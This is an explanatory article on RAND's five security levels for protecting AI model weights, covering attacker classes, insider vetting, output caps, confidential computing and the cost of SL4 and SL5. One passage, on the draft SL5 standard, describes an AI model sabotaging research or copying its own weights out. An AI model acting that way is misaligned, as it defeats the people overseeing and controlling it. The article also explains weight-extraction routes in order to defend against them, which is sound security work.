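# RAND's five security levels for AI model weights and its measures against insiders

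## How RAND defines the attackers and the five levels

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns during training. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has billions of them, and together they determine what the model can do. They are stored as ordinary, though very large, files, and anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines. Companies that sell access to their best models therefore usually keep the weights private. Customers send text to the company's servers and get text back.

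*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, sets out what it would take to protect model weights from theft. It defines two matching scales. Operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, sorts attacking operations by people, time, budget and existing access. The security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe the protection a company needs against each class, so SL3 corresponds to OC3.

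### Why the weights

Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to run about 750 words through a finished model. Those prices are old, but whatever the current figures, a thief gets the weights without paying for the computing, data and research that produced them.

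The thief also escapes the owner's supervision. Sella Nevo, the lead author, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a company's monitoring of its customers stops mattering once somebody runs the model independently, and that further training can remove the refusals the company trained in. Nevo worries less about lost commercial advantage than about somebody using a model to do something terrible, perhaps with a biological weapon, in which case the company having a better model a few months later is little comfort.

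RAND counted only one leak, "arguably two", of a model among the best of its day. The best-known leak, of Meta's Llama in 2023, was barely a theft, because Meta was giving the weights to nearly anyone who asked and planned to release them anyway, as Nevo pointed out to Rodriguez and Harris. Most of the evidence behind the framework therefore comes from break-ins elsewhere, including at Google and Microsoft, in US intelligence agencies and in Iran's nuclear programme. That evidence applies only if stealing weights would work in much the same way.

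Research ideas and training data are also worth stealing, but RAND chose to focus on the weights partly because they are easier to guard. Training data often comes from the public web or commercial brokers, so the company never had sole control of it. Many engineers need to know the architecture, the layout of the network before training, and it is small enough for one of them to memorize. Weights run to terabytes, which makes copying easier to notice or block, and most work with them doesn't require reading the whole file. RAND excluded openly released models, since guarding one copy of a public file has no benefit, as well as tampering with a model and misuse through ordinary customer access.

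Two years later, RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), which deals with the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some of these fill tens of thousands of lines of code, while others take a few sentences. The attention mechanism, which is central to today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party, and no cap on outgoing data would stop that. The paper reports no strong correlation between an idea's strategic value and how easy it is to defend.

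Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once. A stolen idea is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it, but that person can apply it to every model they train afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore kept the five attacker classes and added a second scale of "insight security levels" that builds on the first. Its main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people hold all of it. They list 44 methods of attack, including six new ones such as reading over someone's shoulder or coaxing a secret out of an employee in conversation. A company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2, so a claim to have reached "SL4" is incomplete unless it specifies what it covers.

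### Five classes of operation

Nevo and colleagues define the classes as follows. The 2026 report reprints the definitions unchanged.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own tools, no access |
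| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; the insider has far less money and skill but significant access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, with experience in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
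| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The same state powers, with infrastructure and access built up over decades |

These categories classify operations rather than attackers. A capable criminal group counts as OC2 while it is attacking many targets at random. The most capable states appear in both OC4 and OC5. RAND estimates that each can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

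The budgets also understate what a state can do, because they cover a single operation, not the tools the state already owns. For this reason, RAND warns against judging an attack by its list price. A way of breaking into a web browser might cost $500,000 to develop, but an agency that already has one can reuse it for much less.

OC3 combines two dissimilar attackers, a group of ten professional criminals with a million dollars and a disgruntled researcher who lacks their money and skills but has a login. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either takes a similar investment. The measures against them overlap only in part, and SL3 includes both sets.

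### Scoring 38 ways in

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts to judge what each class of attacker can do. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Six came from government national security work and six from the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organisations, and two specialised in insider threats.

From the interviews and the published record the authors drew up 38 attack vectors, each a distinct way of getting closer to the weights. They sorted these into nine categories:

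- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers
- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks, which go through a supplier's products or staff
- human intelligence, such as bribery

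RAND included an attack vector if its researchers found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases, which outsiders cannot check.

Each vector then got five scores, one per attacker class. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. The score is for one operation against an average technology company with only commonplace defences, roughly those of SL1. "Success" means a real step towards the weights, which may fall well short of stealing them. The score also accounts for whether the attacker would be willing to try, which may help explain why a military takeover of the site scores 1 for OC4 and only 2 for OC5.

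The numbers are less exact than they look. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of figures. RAND describes the result as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not an average. The text gives the number of attacks that only states can manage as eight in one place and "about a dozen" in another, while the table has nine vectors that score 1 for every class up to OC3.

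The scores help decide which security level first includes a defence. A measure against a given vector belongs at the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that vector. For example, attackers from OC1 to OC5 score 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 on exploiting flaws in the encryption or authentication of the access control system. The first score above 1 is at OC3, so measures against such flaws start at SL3. Amateurs (OC1) already score 3 on attacking software that a company has neglected to update, so a rule about updates starts at SL1.

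A score of 1 can still mean up to a one-in-five chance, which under the rule is low enough to leave for a higher level. RAND did not apply the rule mechanically, but adjusted the lists over several rounds with the experts, partly to add overlapping defences in case one failed.

### The five levels

A system at SL1 "can likely thwart amateur attempts". The company asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, installs updates within about two weeks and logs who opens the weights. Any decent cloud provider supplies much of this.

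A system at SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals. The weights are stored only on servers, not on laptops. Staff need a physical security key to access them, and an outside firm has to test the system before anyone calls it secure. RAND assumes no hostile insiders at SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

SL3 should likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Authorised staff can no longer read the weights directly and must use an approved interface that makes copying hard. Changes to sensitive code need multi-party authorisation, meaning at least two people must approve them. The company also needs two independent security layers, meaning the security team believes each would hold even if every other layer failed completely.

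SL4 is meant to withstand most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, which in practice means ordinary state espionage. At this level, RAND no longer relies on software at the critical points. Hardware must enforce the output limit, a cap on how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights. For example, the cables can be too slow to carry the weights out in any useful time. Confidential computing, where available, keeps the weights encrypted and shielded from the rest of the machine during use. The number of independent layers rises to four.

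RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. It asks only that a company could make a "plausible" case that its system would stop most of the operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Except when they are being used to serve customers, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. Hardware and software come only from the company itself or from an extremely reliable source, and the system has eight independent layers of security. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible.

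The number of layers doubles at each step because attackers at these levels are likely to have some zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Nevo explained to Rodriguez and Harris that stacking defences multiplies the odds against the attacker. If each layer had a one-in-ten chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, two layers would fail together once in 100 attempts and four once in 10,000. It is hard to keep failures unrelated, though, and four layers that one administrator can switch off effectively count as one.

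### A level is not its checklist

Each level has a definition and a benchmark, which are easy to confuse. A system meets the definition if it stops a given class of attacker. The benchmark is the list of measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum needed to do that. RAND calls these lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

A company could implement every item on the lists and still fail to achieve the intended security. The vectors are alternative routes to the same files, so defending one does not protect another, and an attacker could still steal a forgotten copy from a badly guarded server. The lists also cover only attacks that Nevo and colleagues knew about. Many of their national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, which suggests that any list based on known cases will tend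 to be too weak. The scores date from 2024, and Nevo and colleagues marked seven of the 38 vectors, including all five AI-specific ones, as liable to change very rapidly.

Trying to break in is a more direct test of security than counting the measures in place. From SL3 upwards, the benchmark includes an elite outside team that gets the source code and an employee's credentials and then tries to break in. But such a team can only imitate some attackers, and no company can hire a team of a thousand people with a billion-dollar budget for a test.

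RAND publishes lists of security measures, although general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND objects that two companies can then arrive at wildly different ideas of "secure", which is tolerable when only their own money is at stake. In choosing lists, RAND accepted the risk that a company works through the list and neglects its own particular weak spots.

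The outcome is also weaker than it sounds, because a system can stop most operations and still lose the weights. Suppose it stops 95% of attempts by some class of attacker (an illustrative figure, as the definitions put no number on "most"). The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves about a 64% chance of at least one success. One is enough, since nobody can call back a copied file. To limit the risk over 20 attempts to 5%, the system would have to stop about 99.7% of them.

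This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which real ones may not be. If all 20 relied on the same flaw, they would succeed or fail together, and the overall risk would stay near 5%. The risk would rise if attackers learned from each failure and fall if defenders learned faster. RAND doesn't do this calculation, but it does say that its scores are for a single operation and that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts.

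### Where the experts agreed and where they split

The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2. Some wanted SL3 slightly stricter and others slightly looser, but on SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about the basics. Some told RAND that the SL3 list was already enough against every attacker, including states, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. These views contradict each other, so a "center of mass" between them is a weak finding. The SL4 and SL5 benchmarks are better read as RAND's own judgement, informed by the experts.

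The experts' scores varied little for ordinary hacking but a great deal for physical access, supply chains and human intelligence operations, where fewer people have experience and more of the evidence is secret. Most experts agreed that nobody really knew how to score the AI-specific attacks.

The disagreement persisted when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted another 20 experts two years later. These experts again agreed on the two lowest levels but split over costly physical protections such as soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. Their views partly followed their careers. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that such measures were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential against states.

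## Limiting, vetting and supervising the people with access

A company's own staff can reach the weights without breaking into anything. At SL2, the whole relevant development team may have access, and researchers can copy the weights between company servers. RAND still doesn't call for defenses against insiders until SL3, and its scores for human intelligence attacks explain most of that choice.

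| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Company leaders knowingly giving access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Pressure on the company, for example through an investor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Bribery and extortion have at most a 20% chance of success for attackers below OC3 but a 60–80% chance at OC3, so staff measures start at SL3. Planting candidates and using investor pressure only become feasible at OC4, so defences against them can wait until SL4.

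The middle row fits less well. Leaders who sell access score 2 at OC3, so SL3 should include a defence against them. But at SL3 employees report security risks to the company's leadership, which helps little if the leaders are the ones selling access. SL4 is the first level at which the company must tell employees how to report outside it, for instance to the FBI, when a senior official is involved.

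### The grudge and the recruiter

The disgruntled researcher in OC3 acts alone. If a state recruited that researcher, they would be part of an OC4 or OC5 operation, even with the same access. A company at SL3 might be able to stop the researcher acting alone but still lose its weights if the same person worked for a state.

RAND argues that recruiting an insider is easier than people without intelligence experience assume. They imagine a foreign agent asking an employee to betray the company, which most would refuse and some would report. But the recruiter can pretend to be anyone and choose a story to suit the target. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hear about a scheme to slow it down. Another might accept payment for trying out a demo product. A third might copy one unimportant file as a favour, after which the recruiter threatens to report the employee unless they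 continue.

Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade. She started because she opposed US policy in Central America, and good pay would not have removed that motive. A state can also train its agents before they apply for the job, and even before it picks the target, since many employers look for similar candidates. An investor can buy an innocent-looking stake and later push for a partnership that gives another institution legitimate access.

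Much insider risk comes from employees' honest mistakes. Restricting what staff can do limits the damage from these mistakes, from deliberate abuse, and from outsiders who have taken over an employee's account.

### Fewer people, and less that each can do

Sella Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that no head of a leading AI company has 50 employees they can be 98% sure wouldn't steal the weights. Even with 50 such employees, the chance that at least one would steal them is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With 20, it would still be about 33%. To reduce the risk to 5% with 50 people, the company would need to be 99.9% sure of each.

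The 98% is an illustration. The calculation assumes that people's decisions are independent, which they may not be, and that everyone in the group can read the full weights. A company can therefore reduce the number of people with access or change what their access lets them do, and RAND's measures for SL3 include both.

RAND limits access to the weights as follows:

- 100 people may run their own code on the weights, with an output limit
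- 50 people may work with them directly on an isolated network
- 20 people may make copies

Outside services get no access, and employees have to renew their permissions periodically. Everyone with access still has to use a permitted interface, and RAND describes three kinds.

One measure is a set of functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. For ordinary use, a function takes in text and returns the model's answer. Researchers who want to train the model further get a function that takes in their data and returns the results of the model's final layer, and another that takes in corrections and passes them back through the network.

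Certifying such functions is harder than checking that none of them copies the file. Somebody can extract the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns one weight. An engineer who can choose any formula for scoring the model's errors can use the scores to work out the weights.

Another interface lets researchers run any code on a protected server but caps how much data can leave it. This is more flexible because the security team doesn't need to foresee every experiment.

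The most flexible option is an isolated network in a secure room. Engineers can do anything with the weights there, but no phone or storage device may enter or leave. This relies on people being unable to memorize or write down much of the data. RAND considers it promising but expensive and hard to scale, and warns that hidden digital devices may become harder to detect.

### How much may leave

For the capped server, RAND suggests keeping total output per year below, say, 1% of the size of the weights, or 10 GB for a 1 TB model. RAND also gives two example caps: 400 KB an hour for a server, and 1 GB a month for each approved researcher. The table shows how much output each would allow. The last column assumes that a thief needs only 100 GB, for reasons explained below.

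| Allowance | Output per year | Time to take 1 TB | Time to take 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server at 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 29 years |
| One researcher at 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 83 years | 8 years |
| 50 researchers at 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |
| 100 researchers at 1 GB a month each | 1,200 GB | 10 months | 1 month |

The server in these examples stays well below the 1% limit, at 0.35% of the model a year, but a single researcher's quota slightly exceeds it, and 50 researchers could together take out 60% of the model. RAND suggests 50 accounts when it describes the quotas but allows 100 people this kind of access in its list of caps, which would double the total.

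The quota still makes sense against one dishonest researcher, who would need decades to take the whole file, but is much weaker against an attacker who controls dozens of accounts. To meet the 1% limit, a company has to apply it to everyone's combined output, which is how RAND words the rule before giving the examples.

A thief may also need much less than the full terabyte. Models often work reasonably well with each weight rounded to 4 bits, which shrinks the file to 250 GB if the original uses 16 bits per weight. Many models are also "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parts at a time. RAND thinks that a quarter of such a model might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the rounded model would be about 63 GB.

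RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the file size, and preferably less. If the effective size is 100 GB, the 1% limit becomes 1 GB a year, and even the 400 KB server exceeds it.

Nobody knows whether 1% is the right figure. RAND doubts that a thief could use such a small share of the weights, but says this could change. The approach also depends on dangerous models being large. If a 3.5 GB model became dangerous, the slowest server in the table would release a complete copy within a year.

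### How few is few enough

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the number drops to roughly the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND's limits fall between these positions. Only 20 people may copy the weights, but 170 can have some form of special access if the three groups don't overlap.

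These restrictions weigh heavily on research. Many current research methods, including popular tools for debugging and for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), give the user full access to the weights. As people run them today, they don't meet the requirements of any of the three interfaces. Researchers could move this work to the isolated room, but only 50 people may use it, and they would have to leave their usual devices outside.

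RAND argues that better interfaces can ease much of the trade-off between security and productivity. This is convincing for the certified functions, because a thousand people who cannot extract the weights are less of a risk than 20 who can. It is less convincing for the capped server if each new user gets a separate quota, because total output then grows with the number of users. Better interfaces don't help with people whose job is to copy the weights, and for that group the experts who want very few people to have access have the better case.

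### Making people act together

Limiting access to even 20 trusted people is not enough if any one of them can act alone. SL3 has a two-person rule for changes to sensitive code, and RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass it with a "force submit" button or by editing the files directly. Security staff must review other sensitive actions before they go ahead.

Several people must approve each time the weights are copied in full, for example to set up a new data centre. One of them must be a senior executive, such as the head of information security, and the approval covers only a fixed number of copies.

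Nevo's figures give a rough idea of how much it helps if a theft requires two insiders instead of one. If each of 50 people has a 2% chance of being willing to steal, there is a 64% chance that at least one is willing, but only a 26% chance that at least two are. Those two would also need the right roles and would have to find each other. That is difficult for two people with private grudges, but much easier if the same state has recruited both.

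At SL4, RAND adds a review period of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that handles the weights, so that other people have time to notice and block them. Otherwise, an attacker who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight, without recruiting anyone.

The rules for entering the room also become stricter. At SL4, one person, or even two together, cannot physically reach the machines without further approval. At SL5, nobody may work with the system alone, however senior or trusted.

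The company also watches what people do with their access. From SL3 it checks a sample of sensitive activity by hand, uses software to look for unusual behaviour, and tells employees about the monitoring to deter misuse. It also sets traps, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has reason to open, although many experts believe that these traps don't work.

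Colleagues can also give warning. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data out. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This supports training staff to report what they see, but it also suggests that nobody noticed anything in most cases.

### Vetting, from background checks to bodyguards

At SL3, the company runs background checks on all employees. Those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems go through extensive screening every six months. RAND also suggests that employees sign a statement about the consequences of a breach. Signing one appears to make them more likely to follow the rules.

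At SL4, anyone with access to the internal network or code comes under a programme like the one the US government requires for handling classified data. People with direct access to the weights come under one like the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for staff who work with nuclear weapons. That involves some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies.

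The company also occasionally tests employees' integrity. RAND says it is unclear how well such tests predict behaviour, but that at least some kinds deter misconduct. Investors need vetting too, because a shareholder with enough influence could put pressure on the whole company.

At SL5, senior officials and people who handle sensitive material get counterintelligence support and physical protection, such as bodyguards, which makes them harder to threaten or extort. This protection comes surprisingly late, given that extortion already scores 4 at OC3 and that, as RAND points out, even minor criminals can find out where somebody lives. Background checks are a poor substitute, because a person who passes every check can still give in when somebody threatens their family.

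### Can a company vet against a state?

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies and government specialists, has written more detailed staffing rules for the top level. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assigns every position to one of five "sensitivity levels", based on the person's access to protected models and critical infrastructure. The levels range from SenL-1, for ordinary company access, to SenL-5, for direct custody of the weights.

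Employees' obligations increase with their level. At SenL-1 and SenL-2, they sign a standard confidentiality agreement and acknowledge that the company monitors them. SenL-3 adds a duty to report foreign contacts and restrictions on second jobs. Staff at SenL-4 must also give notice of travel, and some restrictions on SenL-5 staff continue after they leave the company. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and a second authorised person must always be present. At least one SenL-5 employee must take part in approving any operation on the weights.

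The draft by Thiergart and colleagues has the company rescreen staff every 18 months at SenL-1, shortening to every 13 months at SenL-5. People trusted with the weights at SL5 would therefore go more than twice as long between screenings as RAND recommends at SL3. The draft also calls for new checks when monitoring raises a concern or someone moves to a more sensitive role, which may make up for some of the difference.

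It treats AI models as possible insiders too. A model that has gone wrong, or that an attacker has compromised, might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights out. Many of the defences against states would help against this threat, but this version has no measures specifically for it. RAND's caps of 100, 50 and 20 apply only to people.

For the background check, everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US government's security clearance form. At the two highest levels, the company also interviews the employee and their references. But the company can only use sources lawfully open to a private employer. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance, but doubt that it is enough. They list this among the draft's main open questions and say that companies may need the government's help.

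Doubts about vetting are most serious for planted candidates. RAND gives them a better than 80% chance of success in an OC5 operation against an average technology company. A state that has spent years preparing someone will presumably have given them a clean record and convincing references. Requiring two people for every sensitive action helps because it limits what one planted employee can do.

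State law restricts private vetting further. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that a counterintelligence assessment should not be shared with its subject.

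Excluding foreigners would be simpler, but AI companies would lose many of their researchers. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, and its own foreign employees also lost access. The department lifted the rule on June 30.

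Just Security argues for judging people by their contacts and conduct instead of their nationality. The company would look at regular travel to certain countries, continuing ties with their officials and business interests there. Most employees would need only basic checks, and the few who can move raw weights would get the most rigorous ones. This approach is fairer and keeps more researchers, but it works best against people whose ties are visible. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to provide equivalent screening for non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices.

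Government help could fill part of the gap. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later proposal by Nevo for a national programme, includes personnel security among the needs the programme would address. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials 120 days to develop security partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships "may include" help with vetting staff, but the memorandum doesn't guarantee it.

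Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation on access. That would keep the counterintelligence file from the candidate, but the company would be turning people away based on evidence it cannot see.

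## What SL4 and SL5 would cost and whether they can be built

Besides vetting, the obstacles to reaching the top levels include the need for special buildings, chips and a large security team. RAND did not estimate what any of the five levels would cost. Its 2024 report gives budgets for attackers. For defenders, RAND gives headcounts and warns that cost and effort rise significantly with each level.

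### Headcounts instead of prices

At SL3, RAND asks for a security team of two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. At least one of them must have first-hand experience with state-level hackers. At SL4, the team grows to about 100 people. At least ten must have that experience, and the team must include experts who can find unknown flaws in widely used software. RAND doesn't specify a team size for SL5.

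These rules are poorly matched. At a company with 2,000 employees, 5% is already 100 people. At one with 5,000, SL3 alone requires a team of 250, so SL4's staffing rule adds only the required expertise.

Wages are probably the smaller part of the cost. If 100 specialists each cost $500,000 a year (an assumed figure), the team would cost $50 million a year, about a quarter of what Google reportedly spent training Gemini Ultra.

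The loss of speed is harder to estimate in money. At SL4, devices with access may run only software that has passed a thorough review. RAND expects popular machine learning platforms to fail the review because they rely on so much outside code. The company would then have to put great effort into securing them or write its own. The security team also gets "unreasonable" power to overrule developers, managers and customers. At SL5, engineers may not plug an outside device into the isolated network to fix a fault, even while the service is down. Losing a key to the weights means permanently losing that copy. The experts disagreed most about measures like these, which greatly harm productivity and working culture.

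### Later estimates in dollars

The closest thing to a cost estimate for SL5 is in Nevo's IFP proposal for a national programme, which puts full-scale SL5 data centres at "tens of billions" of dollars. Nevo shows no calculation and doesn't separate the extra cost of security from the cost of the chips and buildings that any large AI data centre needs. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, US operators were already planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centres. Much of Nevo's figure could therefore be money that somebody would spend anyway.

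Delay may cost more than shielding and guards. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life. The estimate comes from a model of data centre competitiveness in which permits and grid connections cause the delays, but waiting a year for secure chips would presumably cost as much. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a one-gigawatt site would lose over $5 billion. The potential loss is a good reason to plan early, and IAPS adds that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later.

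### What SL4 adds

At SL4, the company keeps the weights in "protected setups", machines that are physically separate from everything else and have only a few managed connections. A setup can be a single server or a whole data centre. If it is a data centre, even the company's own offices count as outside. The machines must not share a room with untrusted equipment or be visible through a window. RAND suspected that standard cloud services couldn't offer this, although more specialised ones might.

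Every connection runs through simple, special-purpose hardware that accepts only a few kinds of request, such as asking the model for an answer. To find gaps in the isolation, the company runs test software inside the setup that repeatedly tries to copy itself out and contact the internet.

A computer has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing does this in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that the rest of the machine cannot read. According to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, this environment can also prove to outsiders which code it is running. Under RAND's rules, the environment must create the decryption key itself, never release it, and run only audited code that outputs nothing except the model's response.

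RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step, but in 2024 the versions for AI chips were immature and did not protect against physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection depends partly on the computer's main processor, and chip makers' guarantees exclude physical attacks. Current chips also don't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations, each harmless alone, into a sequence that leaks the weights.

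Regulated customers have paid 20 to 30% more for even this incomplete protection than for comparable cloud servers, according to a working estimate in *Confidential AI*, by the technology consultancy Creative Strategies. That premium is a market price and may be well above what the protection costs to provide.

### Four answers at a time

The output limit is the SL4 measure that conflicts most directly with selling access to a model. RAND suggests that hardware should limit the total yearly output of a protected setup to, for example, 5% of the size of the weights. Although this is higher than the 1% allowed at SL3, it includes answers to customers, while the SL3 limit covers only researchers who run their own code on a capped server.

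For a 1 TB model, 5% is 50 GB a year, so the setup may send out about 1.6 KB a second. Models write in tokens, pieces of words that average roughly four characters, or 4 bytes. An answer that appears at 100 tokens a second uses 400 bytes a second, so the setup can serve four people at once.

| Size used for the limit | 5% per year | Output per second | Simultaneous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 TB | 500 GB | 16 KB | 40 |
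| 1 TB | 50 GB | 1.6 KB | 4 |
| 100 GB (a tenth of a 1 TB file) | 5 GB | 160 bytes | Less than half of one |

The last row assumes, as RAND advises, that a thief needs at most a tenth of the file. Compression could increase these numbers several times over, but a public service has to give thousands of answers at once.

Since the limit applies to each setup, a company could serve more people by building more setups. If 100 million people a day each wanted one answer of 500 tokens, the answers would total 200 GB of text a day. One setup may release only 137 MB a day, so the company would need about 1,460 setups, each with its own copy of the weights to guard.

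Together, those setups would send out enough data to carry the entire 1 TB model in five days, so an attacker who controlled all of them could steal it in that time by taking a different slice from each. The limit would still slow down an attacker who had broken into only one, because copying the full file would take 20 years and copying a tenth of it would take two. But across a mass-market service, the permitted traffic is too large for a limit on volume to prevent theft.

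RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and did almost no harm to legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging. The first view makes sense for a small research cluster and the second for a public chatbot.

### Two ways to hold the weights at SL5

RAND offers two ways to store weights at SL5. One is an isolated network, where the company would train its models and do any research that needs direct access to them. Data would rarely leave the network, and only on media such as optical discs after several people had reviewed it. Each disc may hold at most a hundredth of the full weights, and no more than 50 GB in total may leave each month.

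That is 600 GB a year, which for a 1 TB model is 12 times what the 5% limit allows at SL4. The two limits are equal only for a 12 TB model. People inspect what leaves an SL5 network, but a reviewer might easily miss weights hidden among 50 GB of experimental results.

The other option is a sealed device that can run the model but cannot release its weights. RAND expected companies to use such devices to serve customers. The idea comes from hardware security modules, tamper-resistant boxes that protect cryptographic keys and can sign a document with a key without revealing it. RAND's version would hold the complete weights, answer queries and allow limited further training, with the restrictions built into the hardware.

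RAND considered the device far more robust than its other suggestions because nobody, however senior, could read the weights. The device would not stop a customer from misusing the model through ordinary queries, so the company would still have to monitor those.

In 2024, RAND knew of no working example of these sealed devices. A large model runs on many chips at once, so the devices would have to exchange data, and RAND left open how they would do it. It also left open how a company would copy weights into new devices and how to keep the results of training from revealing the weights. The specification for the casing needs work too, because RAND asks for Level 6 of FIPS 140-3, a US standard that has only four levels. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, still described what similar hardware could do for sites where confidential computing is not secure enough.

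### From "currently not possible" to "today"

RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024. The obstacle was mainly engineering, since its list of security measures left out those that needed novel research. Standard products could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined state, and nobody had yet developed replacements. Companies would probably also need the national security community's help, for example in deciding which suppliers to trust.

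RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more optimistic about data centres that only run finished models, and concludes that they can reach SL5 today with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, hardware that lets data through in one direction only. Engineers would check the critical components by mathematical proof. Because the software is fixed and both connections and physical access are tightly restricted, RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

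This solves only part of the problem, because the model still has to be trained elsewhere, and a thief who can steal it there has no reason to attack the secure facility. The design also has not been built, and RAND is urging others to begin detailed design and prototyping.

Nevo's national programme, as set out in IFP's plan, would proceed in a similar order. The Defense or Energy Department would first back small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model that turns out to need protection after training. Full-scale centres would follow, owned by the government and operated with private partners. Other agencies would work on the missing parts, including anti-tamper technology for chips and tools that automatically rewrite insecure software.

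The plan covers two to three years and is meant to make SL5 available without forcing anyone to use it. Nevo doubts that companies would pay for this on their own, because they bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. That argument is convincing for SL5, which mostly benefits the public, but weaker for the lower levels, which also protect the company's own business.

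### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force also wants to keep SL5 available as an option. Thiergart's talk *Security* (2025) described a group of about 40 people who aimed to do this in three years, "ideally shorter". By March 2026, when Thiergart and colleagues published the draft standard, the technical group alone had 100 members. The goal was then that by 2028 or 2029 a company could activate SL5 within six months of deciding to.

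Those six months come after years of preparation, which a company has to start before it has a dangerous model. The first version covers only measures with long lead times, such as buildings, hardware and the organisation to run them. Chip makers need years to develop security features, so a company has to ask for them before the chip's architecture is fixed.

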